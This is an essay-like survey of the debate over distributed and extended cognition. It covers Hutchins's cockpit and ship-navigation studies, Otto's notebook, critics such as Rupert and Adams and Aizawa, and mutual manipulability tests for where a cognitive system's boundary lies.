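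The pilot who isn't flying must speak up whenever the speed is more than five knots off target. He can check this by looking at the salmon bug, instead of remembering the target, reading the dial and subtracting. The bug's base is about ten knots wide on that part of the scale, so if the needle points at any part of it, the speed is within five knots of the target. When he calls out "five knots fast", the flying pilot hears it and can keep looking at the runway.

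An engineer who had written the specifications for the equivalent dial on two Boeing airliners told Hutchins that the specifications didn't give the width of the base. On the drawings, the base just fits between two of the large marks on the scale, so it never hides more than one of them. The pilots found a use for the width that the designers had not thought of.

Neither pilot has to work out the speeds, because each card lists them with the weight they apply to. A wrong card makes every speed wrong at once, much as the missing deviation term shifted every bearing on the ship. But either pilot can catch the mistake at a glance, because the card shows its weight and normally stands a few inches below the gauge.

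Hutchins thinks that calling speed bugs memory aids, as people usually do, repeats the attribution mistake. The bugs give the pilot a different, easier task without improving his memory. The remembering now belongs to the cockpit, by which Hutchins means the pilots, the card, the dials and the talk between them. He calls the whole process memory because the crew creates a record inside the system, the system keeps it, and the crew later uses it to organize what they do.

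By that definition, a sleeper and an alarm clock set the night before also make up a system with a memory. That seems acceptable, since we already speak of a computer's memory without supposing that it recalls the past as a person does. A bigger limitation is the evidence about the pilots. Hutchins had watched over 100 airline flights from the cockpit and was a qualified pilot himself, but his account is deliberately stylized and follows an airline's manual. It explains how the pilots use the speeds in the booklet to adjust the wing, and it doesn't measure how well they remember those speeds. He concedes that reading, hearing and setting the numbers may leave lasting memories in both men, in which case the speeds would be stored in their heads as well as in the cockpit.

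### Otto's notebook

The attribution problem arises for students as well as cockpits. Perkins (1993), in *Person-plus*, considers a student who has put much thought into a well-organized notebook. We can ask what the student alone (the "person-solo") has learned, or what the student and notebook together (the "person-plus") have learned.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook to write down what he learns. He hears of the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes there too. We explain Inga's walk by saying that she wanted to see the exhibition and believed that the museum was on 53rd Street, which she believed even before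 she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that the same explanation fits Otto, that he too believed it before he opened the notebook, and that the notebook holds part of his belief.

A natural objection is that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds an unnecessary step to the explanation. We don't say that Inga believed the address was in her memory and then consulted it. Otto relies on his notebook as constantly and unthinkingly as she relies on her brain, and if he had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have gone there. Under their *parity principle*, something outside the head counts as cognitive if it does a job that we would call cognitive if it happened inside the head.

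"The Extended Mind" counts Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts its contents without checking, and recorded the information there because he had once accepted it. A library book he has never opened might be useful to him, but it fails most of these conditions.

The speed bugs also meet Clark and Chalmers's criteria for an extended mind poorly. The crew resets them for each landing, and both pilots must check them against each other's dials and the card. A pilot who trusted them as Otto trusts his notebook would be breaking the rules. So an extended mind in Clark and Chalmers's sense differs from a cockpit with a memory, and an argument for one doesn't automatically support the other. Otto's notebook is part of Otto's mind, whereas a navigation team, as Blomberg points out, has no single person at its centre whose mind could be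 extended.

### Does using a thing make it part of the mind?

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and later papers. They accept that Otto depends on his notebook and that information passes between them, but deny that this makes the notebook part of his thinking. A mathematician's pencil is closely coupled to the mathematician, yet nobody concludes that the pencil thinks that two and two make four. The horse Clever Hans was coupled to his questioner, but he did not learn arithmetic as a result.

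Adams and Aizawa also argue that a process is cognitive only if its representations have meaning of their own. The ink marks "53rd Street" mean something only because people agreed to use them that way, whereas a thought about 53rd Street, they say, needs no such agreement. They hold that all the processes that meet this standard in fact happen in brains, though they don't claim that thinking outside the head is impossible. They think Hutchins's theory is better described as one of naturally occurring computation.

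*Supersizing the mind* (Clark, 2008) opens with a passage in which the philosopher John Dewey counts hands, feet and "apparatus and appliances of all kinds" as parts of thinking. Clark answers the pencil objection by saying that his view doesn't require the pencil itself to think. A single neuron doesn't think that two and two make four either, but it is part of a system that does. He argues that the question is what role a thing plays in the larger process, and that coupling matters only because it allows the thing to play that role. He answers the point about meaning with the example of someone who solves a logic puzzle by picturing overlapping circles. The circles have their meaning by convention, but he says that picturing them is surely thinking.

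Adams and Aizawa are right that a process can depend on things that aren't part of it, and Clark is right that a part needn't have the abilities of the whole. But they have no agreed test for distinguishing a part of a process from a condition it depends on, and making that distinction requires experiments.

### Rupert's simpler alternative

In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Rupert (2004) proposes what he calls *embedded* cognition, the view that thinking happens inside the organism but relies on its surroundings far more heavily than psychologists used to suppose. This view can accommodate nearly everything that supporters of extended minds have noticed.

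Suppose you are in a room with your best friend and want to say something to her. You could find her by keeping a detailed inner picture of the room and searching it for something that matches your stored picture of her, but it is much less work to remember that she is the only other person there and turn towards whatever moves. Relying on the room this way saves mental effort, but it doesn't make the room part of your mind.

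Rupert agrees that we can't fully understand your behaviour without knowing about the room, but he denies that this makes the room part of your thinking. A historian needs to know about the German economy in the 1920s to understand why Germany invaded Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion. If everything relevant to an explanation counted as part of the thing explained, we would end up with either a vast number of short-lived systems or a single system containing nearly everything.

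When two theories explain the same facts, Rupert prefers the one that requires less change, so supporters of extended minds have to show that their theory explains more. He argues that it explains less, because human memory has peculiarities that notebooks lack. People who learn to pair "John" with "Mary" and are then told to pair "John" with "Ruth" learn the second pair more slowly, because the first interferes. Otto can cross out one name in his notebook and write the other without any such delay. A psychologist who put Otto's notebook and Inga's memory in the same category could no longer say anything so specific about memory.

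Clark replies that interference is a quirk of human memory and isn't essential to memory itself. A Martian whose memories never interfered with one another would still remember things. Clark's view is reasonable for explaining why Otto and Inga both walked to 53rd Street, but Rupert's is better for predicting what mistakes each of them will make, and most of the psychology of memory is about such mistakes.

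Hutchins thinks that Clark has conceded too much to this sort of critic. Clark still treats the brain, at least for now, as the essential core that gathers outside resources around it. Hutchins (2011), in *Enculturating the Supersized Mind*, recommends dropping that assumption. It would certainly have to be dropped for teams to have minds. Rupert warns that most of us become confused at this point. He allows that a group may act as a kind of computational system, but he treats whether it has mental states as a further question.

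### Whose chart is it?

Shalizi accepts that groups can work out what no member could, and cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that markets perform calculations beyond any individual trader. But he thinks the ship is a bad example. Hutchins treats the chart as a representation internal to the navigation system, as a memory is internal to a person. Shalizi says it is an external representation for the quartermaster, the sailor in charge of the plotting, who looks at it and marks it. He finds nothing on the ship that "looks like a representation which can't be localized to a single person".

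Shalizi contrasts this with the brain. We have to suppose that people have ideas to make sense of what they do, but we can't assign an idea to any particular neuron. If a team had thoughts in the same sense, we should find representations that explain its behaviour but can't be assigned to any particular sailor.

Hutchins can answer that what counts as "internal" depends on where one draws the boundary. The chart is outside the quartermaster but inside the team, just as a cell can be outside the heart but inside the body. This is correct, but it doesn't answer Shalizi's objection, because he wants a reason for drawing the boundary around the team.

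A better reply comes from an example in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition* (Hutchins, 2013). People queuing for service keep a public record of the order in which they arrived. In a bakery queue that goes round a corner, each customer may have noticed only the person in front, and the baker serves whoever comes next. Nobody knows that a particular man is twenty-third, yet he is served twenty-third. The queue stores the full order and controls who is served when, even though nobody has that order in their head.

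Shalizi could still say that each link in the queue consists of what one customer knows and where that customer is standing, and that the links together explain everything. We can point to each piece of the queue, which we can't do with an idea in a brain. But the queue does show that a group can hold and use information that none of its members has.

### Can a team know something without being an agent?

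If the plotter marks the ship's position and tells nobody, does the team know where the ship is? The philosopher Ronald Giere, whose view Blomberg reports, says that the plotter knows, and perhaps one or two others, but that the knowledge is neither on the chart nor spread through the team. Giere still calls the team a distributed cognitive system, because he considers "cognitive" a specialist's word that specialists may define as they like. He counts a system as cognitive if it produces knowledge, which the team does every three minutes.

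In *The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Giere (2004) takes the Hubble Space Telescope as an example. Astronomers, engineers, computers and an orbiting mirror together produce knowledge of distant galaxies. Giere argues that we can understand how they do this while treating only the humans as agents, who have aims and act on them. In *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition*, he describes how hard it is to find a suitable agent if one treats the entire Hubble system as a single thinker.

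Blomberg is less sure that a team can have cognition without being an agent. Many things compute, so there must be some reason why a team's computing should matter to a science of the mind and not just to sociology. The obvious reason is that the team is a sort of agent and the computing is its thinking. Without that reason, the word "cognitive" may add nothing to what researchers who study organizations already say. Yet the case for agency is hard to make, because critics can usually explain what a team does by what its members do and say to one another.

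Robert Rupert adds the requirement, which Blomberg endorses, that a group with a mind have representations of its own, not merely signs that prompt thoughts in its members. The bearings, log entries and pencil lines on the ship mean something because sailors read them. Blomberg tentatively suggests that a group's own representations might be ones that have a function in the system without representing anything to anyone in it.

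The order of the bakery queue comes close to Blomberg's description. It also suggests that he has tied cognition too closely to agency, since a queue remembers, in a modest sense, who came first but has no goals. Giere's position fits the queue well, because it lets us say that the queue stores the order and the ship's team stores the ship's position, while keeping "knows" for people. Hutchins would object that a navigation team, unlike a queue, has a goal, and he has written with a colleague that goals may belong to institutions without belonging to any individual. That seems true of some goals. A sailor can take bearings just to get through a shift, while the Navy's procedures keep the ship off the rocks. But people wrote those procedures and officers enforce them, so Giere can identify these people as the agents.

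### A way of looking

By 2013 Hutchins had come to describe distributed cognition as a perspective on all cognition, not a special kind of it. Any process can be seen as distributed at a suitable scale, whether across the interacting people in a navigation team or the interacting neurons in one navigator's brain. Someone who adopts this perspective chooses a scale and asks how the whole arises from its parts. Because the perspective is not a claim about the world, no experiment could prove or disprove it.

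He contrasts this with the extended mind, which does make a claim, namely that some thinking crosses the boundary of the skin and some doesn't. Observation could count for or against that in a given case. He calls the extended mind an important hypothesis *within* the perspective.

Hutchins seemed to make stronger claims in 1995. In the introduction to *Cognition in the Wild*, he says that, depending on how they are organized, groups "must have cognitive properties" that we can't predict from the properties of their members. In the last chapter, he accuses mainstream cognitive science of a serious mistake. A mere perspective can't support that accusation, because if looking at the whole team is a choice of scale, so is looking at one sailor, and neither is an error. Citing the *Palau* as evidence for distributed cognition also becomes pointless, because the lone navigator in his canoe is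 an equally good example.

Brown reports a proposal by the philosopher P. D. Magnus that an activity is distributed cognition only if two things are true: the task would count as cognitive if one person did it all internally, and the actual process isn't all inside anyone's skin. Finding the ship's position on the *Palau* meets both conditions, while working it out with one's eyes shut fails the second. Applying this test requires saying what the task is, which is easy on a ship and much harder for, say, a scientific conference.

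The perspective can still earn its keep by suggesting hypotheses that are open to test. Hutchins gives an example from computer simulation. He and a colleague studied how a community of simulated individuals could come to share a vocabulary with no teacher to tell them the right words. Geoffrey Hinton and a colleague had studied how separate visual modules in a brain could learn to work together to judge depth, also without a teacher. The two programs were quite different, but the solution had the same mathematical form. In both, the parts adjusted step by step so as to increase their *mutual information*, a measure of how much one thing tells you about another:

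I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once you know Y. If a speaker is equally likely to be looking at a fish or a bird, the listener starts with one bit of uncertainty. A word the speaker uses only for fish removes all of it, so the mutual information is one bit. A word the speaker uses for both at random removes none.

The accusation against cognitive science can also be defended, but only as separate empirical claims, such as that most people can't multiply seven-digit numbers in their heads, or that a pilot who never misses a flap setting may be unable to tell you the speeds. Each claim needs its own evidence, which the perspective doesn't provide.

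### Which disagreements are about a word?

One way to decide is to compare what each side predicts. Rupert discusses an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, about old people who manage well at home, where familiar objects remind them what to do, but cannot cope in an institution. Dennett says that moving them separates them from large parts of their minds, while Rupert would say that it takes away things their minds relied on. Both expect the same people to have the same difficulties, and both would advise bringing the familiar objects along. Giere says that whether we should extend our notions of mind and knowledge to the larger systems is not a straightforward question of fact, and he seems right for this kind of case. The choice of word may still matter morally, since throwing away Otto's notebook sounds worse if it is part of Otto.

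The question of whether the team knows the ship's position or only the plotter does is similar. Everyone agrees about who has seen the chart and what would happen if the plotter fainted.

The dispute over whether speed bugs are "memory aids" could be tested. If they improve a pilot's own memory, pilots who have just used them should recall the speeds better with the dials covered than pilots who had to manage without them. If Hutchins is right, they should do no better, and perhaps worse, because they had less need to remember. Airlines could use the answer to judge whether a crew whose speed bugs had failed could fall back on memory or would have to go straight to the card.

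Rupert's point about interference and the answer to the original question about symbols in the head also change what we predict. If a person really carries out long multiplication on an inner sheet of paper, they should be able to continue when someone takes the real sheet away.

The most substantive claim about teams is the 1995 one about organization. Suppose the same ten sailors use the same instruments, and only who talks to whom changes. If the rate of uncorrected errors also changes, then knowing each sailor's abilities was not enough to predict how the team would perform. Shalizi, Rupert and Giere could all accept that result without agreeing that the team thinks.

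## Which causes are parts of the system, and which are only conditions?

The *Palau*'s team can't fix the ship's position without an alidade, a chart, oxygen, and daylight to see the church spire. Most people would count the alidade as part of the system that finds the position, but not the oxygen. A test that justified this distinction would help settle whether Adams and Aizawa are right that supporters of extended minds mistake causes for parts.

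### Changing the part and changing the whole

Neuroscientists have the same problem within the brain. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver based a test on their practice and called it *mutual manipulability*. *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition* (Kaplan 2012) illustrates the test with two experiments on monkeys.

In the 1960s, researchers vibrated monkeys' skin at between 5 and 50 cycles a second and found neurons in the touch area of the cortex that fired in time with the vibration. That firing might have been a by-product that the monkeys didn't use. In 1998, other researchers trained monkeys to report which of two vibrations was faster, then replaced one of the vibrations with electrical pulses delivered directly to those neurons. The monkeys did as well as before. Together, the results make a strong case that these neurons are part of the mechanism for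 telling vibrations apart, because they respond to vibration and stimulating them can replace a vibration in the task.

Craver's test asks for both kinds of result. Let X be the suspected component and φ what it does, and let S be the whole system and ψ what S does. As Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate the test, X's activity is a component of S's behaviour if three things are true:

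- X is part of S (the parthood clause).
- Some change to φ changes ψ (the bottom-up condition).
- Some change to ψ changes φ (the top-down condition).

In symbols, setting φ to φ₁ gives ψ the value f(φ₁), and setting ψ to ψ₁ gives φ the value g(ψ₁). Both changes must work in the circumstances the explanation covers. They must also be interventions in a strict sense that Craver took from the philosopher James Woodward. An intervention on one thing to test its effect on another must not affect the second by any separate route.

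The alidade passes the test. It meets the parthood clause because it is on the ship and in use while the team finds the position. If somebody turns its scale by one degree, the plotted lines no longer meet at a point, so changing the alidade changes the fix. When someone calls for a fix, the operator turns the alidade to the spire, so changing what the team is doing also changes the alidade.

The log is a harder case because, although it lies in the pilothouse and every fix adds three numbers to it, the recorder also speaks each number aloud. If the plotter sets the hoey from the spoken number, an experimenter could alter the written one afterwards without moving the fix. If the plotter is busy and reads the number from the page later, changing 045 to 054 makes the line miss the ship by about two-thirds of a nautical mile. Craver requires only that *some* change works in the relevant circumstances,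 and a plotter entering harbour is often busy, so the log meets this requirement too. An experimenter who altered it only during quiet fixes would wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

Daylight meets the bottom-up condition, since nobody can sight an unlit spire in the dark. It fails the top-down condition, because calling for a fix doesn't make the harbour brighter. People probably mean this one-way dependence when they call daylight a background condition.

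Philosophers disagree about whether the test excludes daylight. Craver and colleagues insist that meeting both of its conditions was only ever meant to be sufficient for being a component. A thing that meets neither is not a component, but if it meets just one, the question stays open. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, point to passages in which Craver used the test more strictly. For example, blood flow in a region of the brain rises when its neurons become active, and Craver ruled out the extra blood as a component because preventing the rise would not stop a person from doing the task.

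The lenient reading therefore doesn't settle whether daylight is part of the system. The strict reading excludes daylight, but it also excludes things that most of us would want to keep. Moving the printed spire a millimetre on the chart would shift every position plotted from it, but plotting a fix never moves the spire. The printed coastline fails the strict test for the same reason, although the pencil lines on the same chart pass it.

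### Kaplan's proposal

The argument over Otto's notebook had stalled because each side started from its own definition of cognition. Kaplan proposed to settle it with Craver's test, which doesn't mention cognition and should work equally well on minds, muscles and toasters. He argues that strength of connection can't replace the test, since a toaster depends heavily on its electric current, but the generator that supplies the current is not part of the toasting mechanism.

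Kaplan starts with clear cases. In one experiment, people learned to reach for targets under normal gravity and then tried again under about twice and about half that gravity. Their reaches changed course and became less accurate. But reaching for something doesn't alter gravity, so he classes gravity as a background condition.

A bluefin tuna can swim about seven times faster than estimates of its muscle power would allow, partly because it makes vortices with its tail and uses them to push itself along. Kaplan counts the vortices as components of a swimming mechanism that extends beyond the fish's skin, because the fish creates them by swimming and would slow down without them. An ocean current driven by the weather may help the tuna just as much, but the tuna doesn't change the current, so by this reasoning it is only a condition.

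Kaplan's gecko example is more doubtful. Geckos climb using microscopic hairs that stick to a surface through weak forces between molecules. Experimenters strengthened the grip by changing a property of the surface called its surface energy, so the bottom-up condition holds. Kaplan says that gripping has no measurable effect on the wall, so he calls the wall a background condition. But a gecko pulls on the wall as hard as the wall pulls on the gecko, so gripping does change the wall, though not its surface energy. Under the test, the investigator must decide which kinds of change count.

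Kaplan provisionally judges that Otto's notebook passes the test. If the notebook gave the wrong street, Otto would go there, and when Otto has something to remember, he writes it in the notebook. Whether Otto's behaviour changes the notebook, however, depends on which behaviour we are explaining. Keeping track of addresses changes what is written in it, but walking to the museum, the original example, only requires Otto to open it and read.

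Kaplan also draws firmer conclusions than his own statement of the test permits. He says that failing the test doesn't prove that something isn't a component, but he excludes gravity and the gecko's wall because they fail it.

### Does the parthood clause assume the answer?

Kaplan's version of the test leaves out the parthood clause. With the clause, we would have to know that the notebook is part of Otto's remembering before we could apply the test, so we couldn't use the test to find that out. Baumgartner and Wilutzky make this objection in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?* and conclude that a neutral test must omit the clause.

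Dropping the clause causes a different problem, because any two things that affect each other would then count as part and whole. Krickel shows this with an everyday example in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*. Tiredness makes people sleep, and sleep makes them less tired, but neither is a component of the other.

Krickel keeps the clause but reads it very weakly, so that one activity is part of another if it happens within the space and time that the other occupies. In this sense, when a mouse finds its way through a maze, its digestion is part of what it is doing. Accepting this doesn't commit us to any claim about how mice navigate, because we still need the two manipulation conditions to distinguish the hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory, from the stomach.

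This is a good reply when everyone agrees on where the behaviour takes place. But suppose the *Palau* can also radio a station ashore, which takes a bearing on the ship's signal and sends it back. Tampering with the station's equipment changes the fix, and calling for a fix makes the station take a bearing. Both manipulations succeed, so whether the station is a component depends on whether it lies within the region where the position-finding happens. It does if that region is the whole bay, but not if it is only the ship. Krickel's thin clause therefore assumes the outer limits within which to look for components, though not which things are components.

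### Can anyone change the whole without changing the parts?

A more technical objection concerns the top-down condition. Baumgartner first made it with Alexander Gebharter, and Baumgartner and Wilutzky apply it to cognition.

Any change to what a whole system is doing already includes a change to at least one of its parts, so nobody can change the whole and then observe the effect on the parts. Similarly, a teacher who raises the average mark of a class has already raised at least one pupil's mark. Woodward's definition requires an intervention to reach its target by a single route, but an intervention on a whole is always *fat-handed*, meaning that it changes the whole and at least one part at once.

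If so, nothing can strictly satisfy the top-down condition. Under Craver's test, neither notebooks nor neurons would then be components of thinking. Baumgartner and Wilutzky still regard neurons as components, so they take this as a reason to reject the test.

Woodward later relaxed the definition so that an intervention may change several things at once, provided that one of them depends on the others in the way a whole depends on its parts. Baumgartner and Wilutzky think this doesn't help, and an experiment that Kaplan also uses illustrates their reason. People copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen, moving each block with a mouse. They looked at the pattern to see which colour they needed, fetched a block, and often looked back to see where it went, rather than memorizing its colour and place together. When they had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, they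 took about three times as long.

Kaplan concludes that the eye movements are components of the copying. But holding the eyes still is a permissible fat-handed intervention only if the eye movements are already part of the copying. Someone who thinks the copying goes on entirely in the brain will call it an ordinary intervention on a cause of the copying, so the experimenter has to decide whether the eye movements are components or causes before interpreting the result.

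The results also fit two accounts that predict the same correlations. In the first, the eye movements are part of the copying. In the second, the two are separate but change together because whatever changes one also changes the other. Baumgartner and Wilutzky conclude that an experiment can show that something is *not* a component of a cognitive process but can never prove that it is. They treat the extent of cognition as a pragmatic matter, which researchers settle by weighing explanatory power, predictive strength, simplicity and fit with accepted theory. The first account explains why nobody can separate the eye movements from the copying, while the second is simpler, and people who disagree about minds will probably disagree about which of these advantages matters more.

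Their argument assumes that the behaviour is distinct from the organized activity of its parts. They find this very plausible for mental states, but it is much less plausible for a position fix, which seems to consist only of sighting, reporting, writing and plotting. The objection to the top-down condition still applies to the ship, but the pessimistic conclusion about evidence mostly doesn't.

### Arms, eyes and gestures

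The test may also count too many things as components. Krickel points out that the arm movements of people copying blocks pass it. They happen within the copying, holding the arms still disrupts the copying, and changing the pattern to be copied changes the movements. By the same reasoning, the legs are components of finding one's way to a museum, and the lips are components of speaking. Nobody in the debate, including Kaplan, thinks this shows that the mind extends into the arm. Krickel calls this problem the Challenge of Trivial Extendedness.

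Background conditions can be wrongly counted as components in a similar way. Krickel discusses Craver's example of the heart and a task in which people complete a word from its first few letters. Stopping the heart stops the performance, and a torturous enough version of the task affects the heartbeat. Other philosophers, following a suggestion of Craver's, reply that the heart's influence is too crude to make it a component. Interfering with the heart can stop the performance, but it can't change which words the person produces. The same reply rules out the sailors' oxygen, but not the arms, because nudging an elbow puts a block in a slightly different place.

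Krickel accepts that arms are components of the copying but asks whether they are also components of the general ability that psychologists use block-copying to study, such as keeping information in mind for a short time. Psychologists can test the same ability with other tasks, and a component of the ability should turn up in all of them. Arms are ruled out because people can instead say aloud where each block should go. Eye movements would presumably be ruled out too if people could copy a pattern by touch while blindfolded. Krickel's best candidate for a component outside the brain is gesture in spatial problem-solving. People gesture more when a problem is harder, they gesture even in the dark and on the telephone, and they solve fewer problems when they aren't allowed to gesture.

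One task that uses the ability but not the component is enough to show that the component isn't part of the ability. Showing that it is part of the ability would strictly require running every possible task. Krickel notes that this test is just as demanding for people who want to keep cognition inside the head. For example, copying by touch would presumably also need much less of the visual cortex.

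On the ship, the alidade is a component of the visual fix but not of the general ability to find a position at sea, because the radar plotters worked without it and the Micronesian navigators used neither an alidade nor a chart. Trivial extension is no problem for someone who wants to know which system produced a particular fix, since the alidade helped to produce it. But it doesn't follow that a team without alidades can't navigate.

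### What lies between the call and the pencil mark?

One reply to the charge of fat-handedness is to divide the behaviour into stages. An experimenter who starts a fix acts only on its beginning, which can cause later events in the ordinary way. Krickel's version of this reply, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, is that an early stage of the behaviour affects the part, which then affects a later stage. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, had already described the relation as one of lying causally in between.

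In 2021 Craver and colleagues adopted this idea and revised the test. They describe a behaviour by its input and its output, and count as components the things that lie causally between the two. In a worm that backs away when something touches its head, the touch is the input and the backward movement is the output. A particular neuron is a component of this reversal if experiments give these results:

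- When the experimenter touches the head but prevents the neuron from firing, the worm's reversal changes or fails to happen.
- When the experimenter makes the neuron fire directly, the worm reverses.
- When the experimenter touches the head and the worm reverses, the neuron fires.
- The firing is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all the experiments.

The last requirement, which they call matching, prevents someone from ignoring the firing rates and concluding that the neuron's firing lies between the brushing of the worm's head and the neuron's death. Brushing makes the neuron fire faster, and making it fire fast enough with an electrode can kill the neuron, but brushing a worm with a hair never kills its neurons.

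On the ship, we treat the call for a fix as the input and the position marked on the chart as the output. We can then run the three kinds of experiment on four candidates.

| Candidate | Block or alter it during a fix | Set it going without a call | Call for a fix and watch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alidade | A line goes missing or lands in the wrong place | Three unprompted sightings, duly reported, lead to a marked position | It swings round to the landmark |
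| Log | A busy plotter draws a wrong line | Three bearings written on the page lead a busy plotter to mark a position | New numbers appear |
| Printed chart | The marked position is wrong | There is nothing to set going | The print stays the same |
| Daylight | The operator can't see the spire | Brighter light marks no position | The light stays the same |

Matching affects how an experimenter should interfere. Giving the plotter a bearing of 045 or 046 for the spire tests whether alidade readings normally determine the fix. A bearing of 153 would stop the work while everyone asked what had gone wrong, so it would test how the team handles absurd numbers instead.

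The alidade and the log pass the test, and we don't have to change the whole to see what happens to a part. But the test gives the same results for the printed chart and the daylight, although we would like to treat them differently.

Craver and colleagues acknowledge that their test misses some real components. The bottom bracket of a bicycle holds the spindle that the pedals turn. The bicycle won't move without it, but pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and nobody can make the bicycle move by changing the bracket. They still count it as a component because it takes part in an event between the pedalling and the bicycle's movement. The printed chart seems to be a similar component. The test also misses components that have a back-up. If a surgeon removes one kidney, the other usually takes over its work, so the removal shows no effect. The ship's log also has a back-up, the recorder's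 voice.

Baumgartner and Casini reply that if the bracket counts as a component, so do gravity, moderate temperatures and oxygen, because they also influence what happens between the pedalling and the moving. Requiring components to be parts of the bicycle would exclude them, but Craver and colleagues dropped the parthood clause and called its removal a benefit of the revision. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that either every standing condition is a component or we must again say in advance what the whole system is. The same choice applies to the chart and the daylight. We can include the chart by defining the system as the crew and its equipment, but then we have decided that the chart is a component rather than discovered it.

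They also show that something can pass all the revised experiments without carrying any influence from input to output. To adapt their abstract example to the log, suppose the recorder writes in it only when there is plenty of time, and the plotter consults it only when there isn't. During a calm fix, the experimenter sees new numbers appear. During a rushed one, the plotter works from whatever old numbers are on the page, so altering or removing them changes the fix, and writing in suitable bearings produces a fix. Every experiment succeeds, yet no bearing that an operator takes ever reaches the chart through the log. The remedy is to keep the circumstances the same throughout, block any other routes from input to output, and check that changing the input still changes the output.

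A test that can show that something is a component, but never that it isn't, also favours supporters of extended cognition. Gillett et al. (2022) warn of "cognitive bloat", in which the mind expands to include everything that affects it, and they recommend the revised test to both supporters and opponents of extended cognition. Baumgartner and Casini object that the test isn't neutral, because no result could show that something outside the body is *not* a component. This seems right if the revised test is used alone. Opponents would need a separate argument for exclusion, such as evidence that no influence passes through the object at all.

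Baumgartner and Casini prefer an alternative that uses fat-handedness. They look for the smallest set of parts such that every cause of the behaviour also changes at least one part in the set, however many new causes researchers discover. This approach includes both kidneys and excludes the bicycle's bracket. It can rule things out, but only provisionally, because someone may discover a cause that breaks the pattern. It also restores the parthood clause, so investigators still have to say where the behaviour takes place.

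### What an investigator has to settle first

When a behaviour has a definite beginning and end, these experiments can show that the alidade carries information from the call to the pencil mark, and that the log does so only when the plotter is busy, so altering a page on a quiet day makes no difference. They can also show that a supposed component contributes nothing. But they can't settle whether a steady support, such as the printed chart, counts as a part or a condition.

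The investigator first has to choose the circumstances, the range of normal values, how far from the ship to look, and how to describe the behaviour. The description is the most important choice, because changing it can reverse a result.

Whether the gyrocompass counts as a part of the system or a condition depends on how we describe the behaviour. It plainly mattered, since the crew had to reorganize its work when the gyrocompass failed. But it runs all the time, so if the input is the call for a fix, the gyrocompass doesn't respond to the input and looks like a background condition. If we instead describe the behaviour as turning the ship's real position and heading into a mark on the chart, the input is that position and heading. The gyrocompass then passes the test, because it keeps the alidade's scale aligned with north when the ship turns, and offsetting it moves the marked position.

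The status of the mark left by the previous fix also depends on what is being explained. The mark is part of the starting point in an explanation of a single fix, but it is a component in an explanation of how the team tracked the ship through the harbour, because the team uses the mark from each fix to prepare the next one.

Even light can be a component of the system. The direction from which the spire's light arrives depends on where the ship is, unlike the brightness of the day. In the earlier example, the light comes from 045 at one fix and from 053 three minutes later. Fog that blocks this light stops the team from getting the bearing, and a prism that bends it by one degree would move the plotted line. If the behaviour begins with the ship's real position, the light travelling from the spire to the alidade lies causally between input and output, just as the alidade does. An investigator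 who doesn't want to include the mile or more of air between the spire and the ship can define the behaviour as beginning at the operator's eye instead, but has to choose before doing the experiments, because the choice determines what they will show.

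## Can the boundary of a system be measured?

Mutual manipulability, the test of changing the part and then the whole, works only after an investigator has said roughly where the system's boundary is. Several groups of researchers have hoped to find the boundary by measurement instead.

### Where the traffic thins out

Hutchins treats distributed cognition as a way of looking, but he thinks that once an investigator has picked a scale, the boundaries at that scale are a matter of fact. They depend on the relative density of information flow: a boundary lies where much information passes among the things on one side and little passes across. A centre is a place where the flow is especially dense, and a system may have one centre, several or none. The skin may be a real boundary for a person using tools, because signals change so much there. He adds that a boundary can move while people work.

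Herbert Simon had a similar idea in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. Over a short time, each part behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long time, the others affect it, but only through their overall state.

Suppose five identical water tanks, A to E, stand in a row, with a pipe from each to the next. For each centimetre of difference in level, the pipes A–B and C–D raise the lower tank by 1 centimetre a second. The pipe B–C carries a hundredth as much, and D–E a ten-thousandth. Tank A starts with 80 centimetres of water and the others start empty.

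After five seconds, A and B are at about 39 centimetres, and C and D are at about 1. After ten minutes, A, B, C and D are all near 20, while E is at about 1. A day later, all five are at 16. The boundary should be drawn around A and B to study the first few seconds, and around A to D to study the first ten minutes. Both boundaries are correct for the same pipes. Simon's point about inner details also holds, since the slow filling of E depends on the common level of the other four tanks and hardly at all on how they reached it.

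On the *Palau*, the pelorus operator and the alidade are like A and B. To line up the hairline, the operator looks, turns the sight and looks again several times within a few seconds. The operator and the recorder exchange a number only every three minutes. Judged by density of flow, the system is therefore the operator and the alidade for anyone studying a single sighting, and the team for anyone studying fixes.

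The amount of information a link carries is a poor guide to its importance, though. A bearing in whole degrees is one of 360 numbers, so it carries at most log₂ 360 ≈ 8.5 bits, and the three bearings for a fix carry at most about 25. Far more information passes between the operator's eye and hand, or even in ordinary talk on the bridge. An investigator who looked for the sparsest link would therefore draw the boundary at the telephone line, splitting a team that cannot produce a fix without it. Hutchins suspects that intelligent systems have dense regions separated by sparser ones at *every* scale. If he is right, a map of information flow will show many boundaries, and the investigator will still have to decide which one matters for the behaviour in question.

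### The mouse that misbehaved

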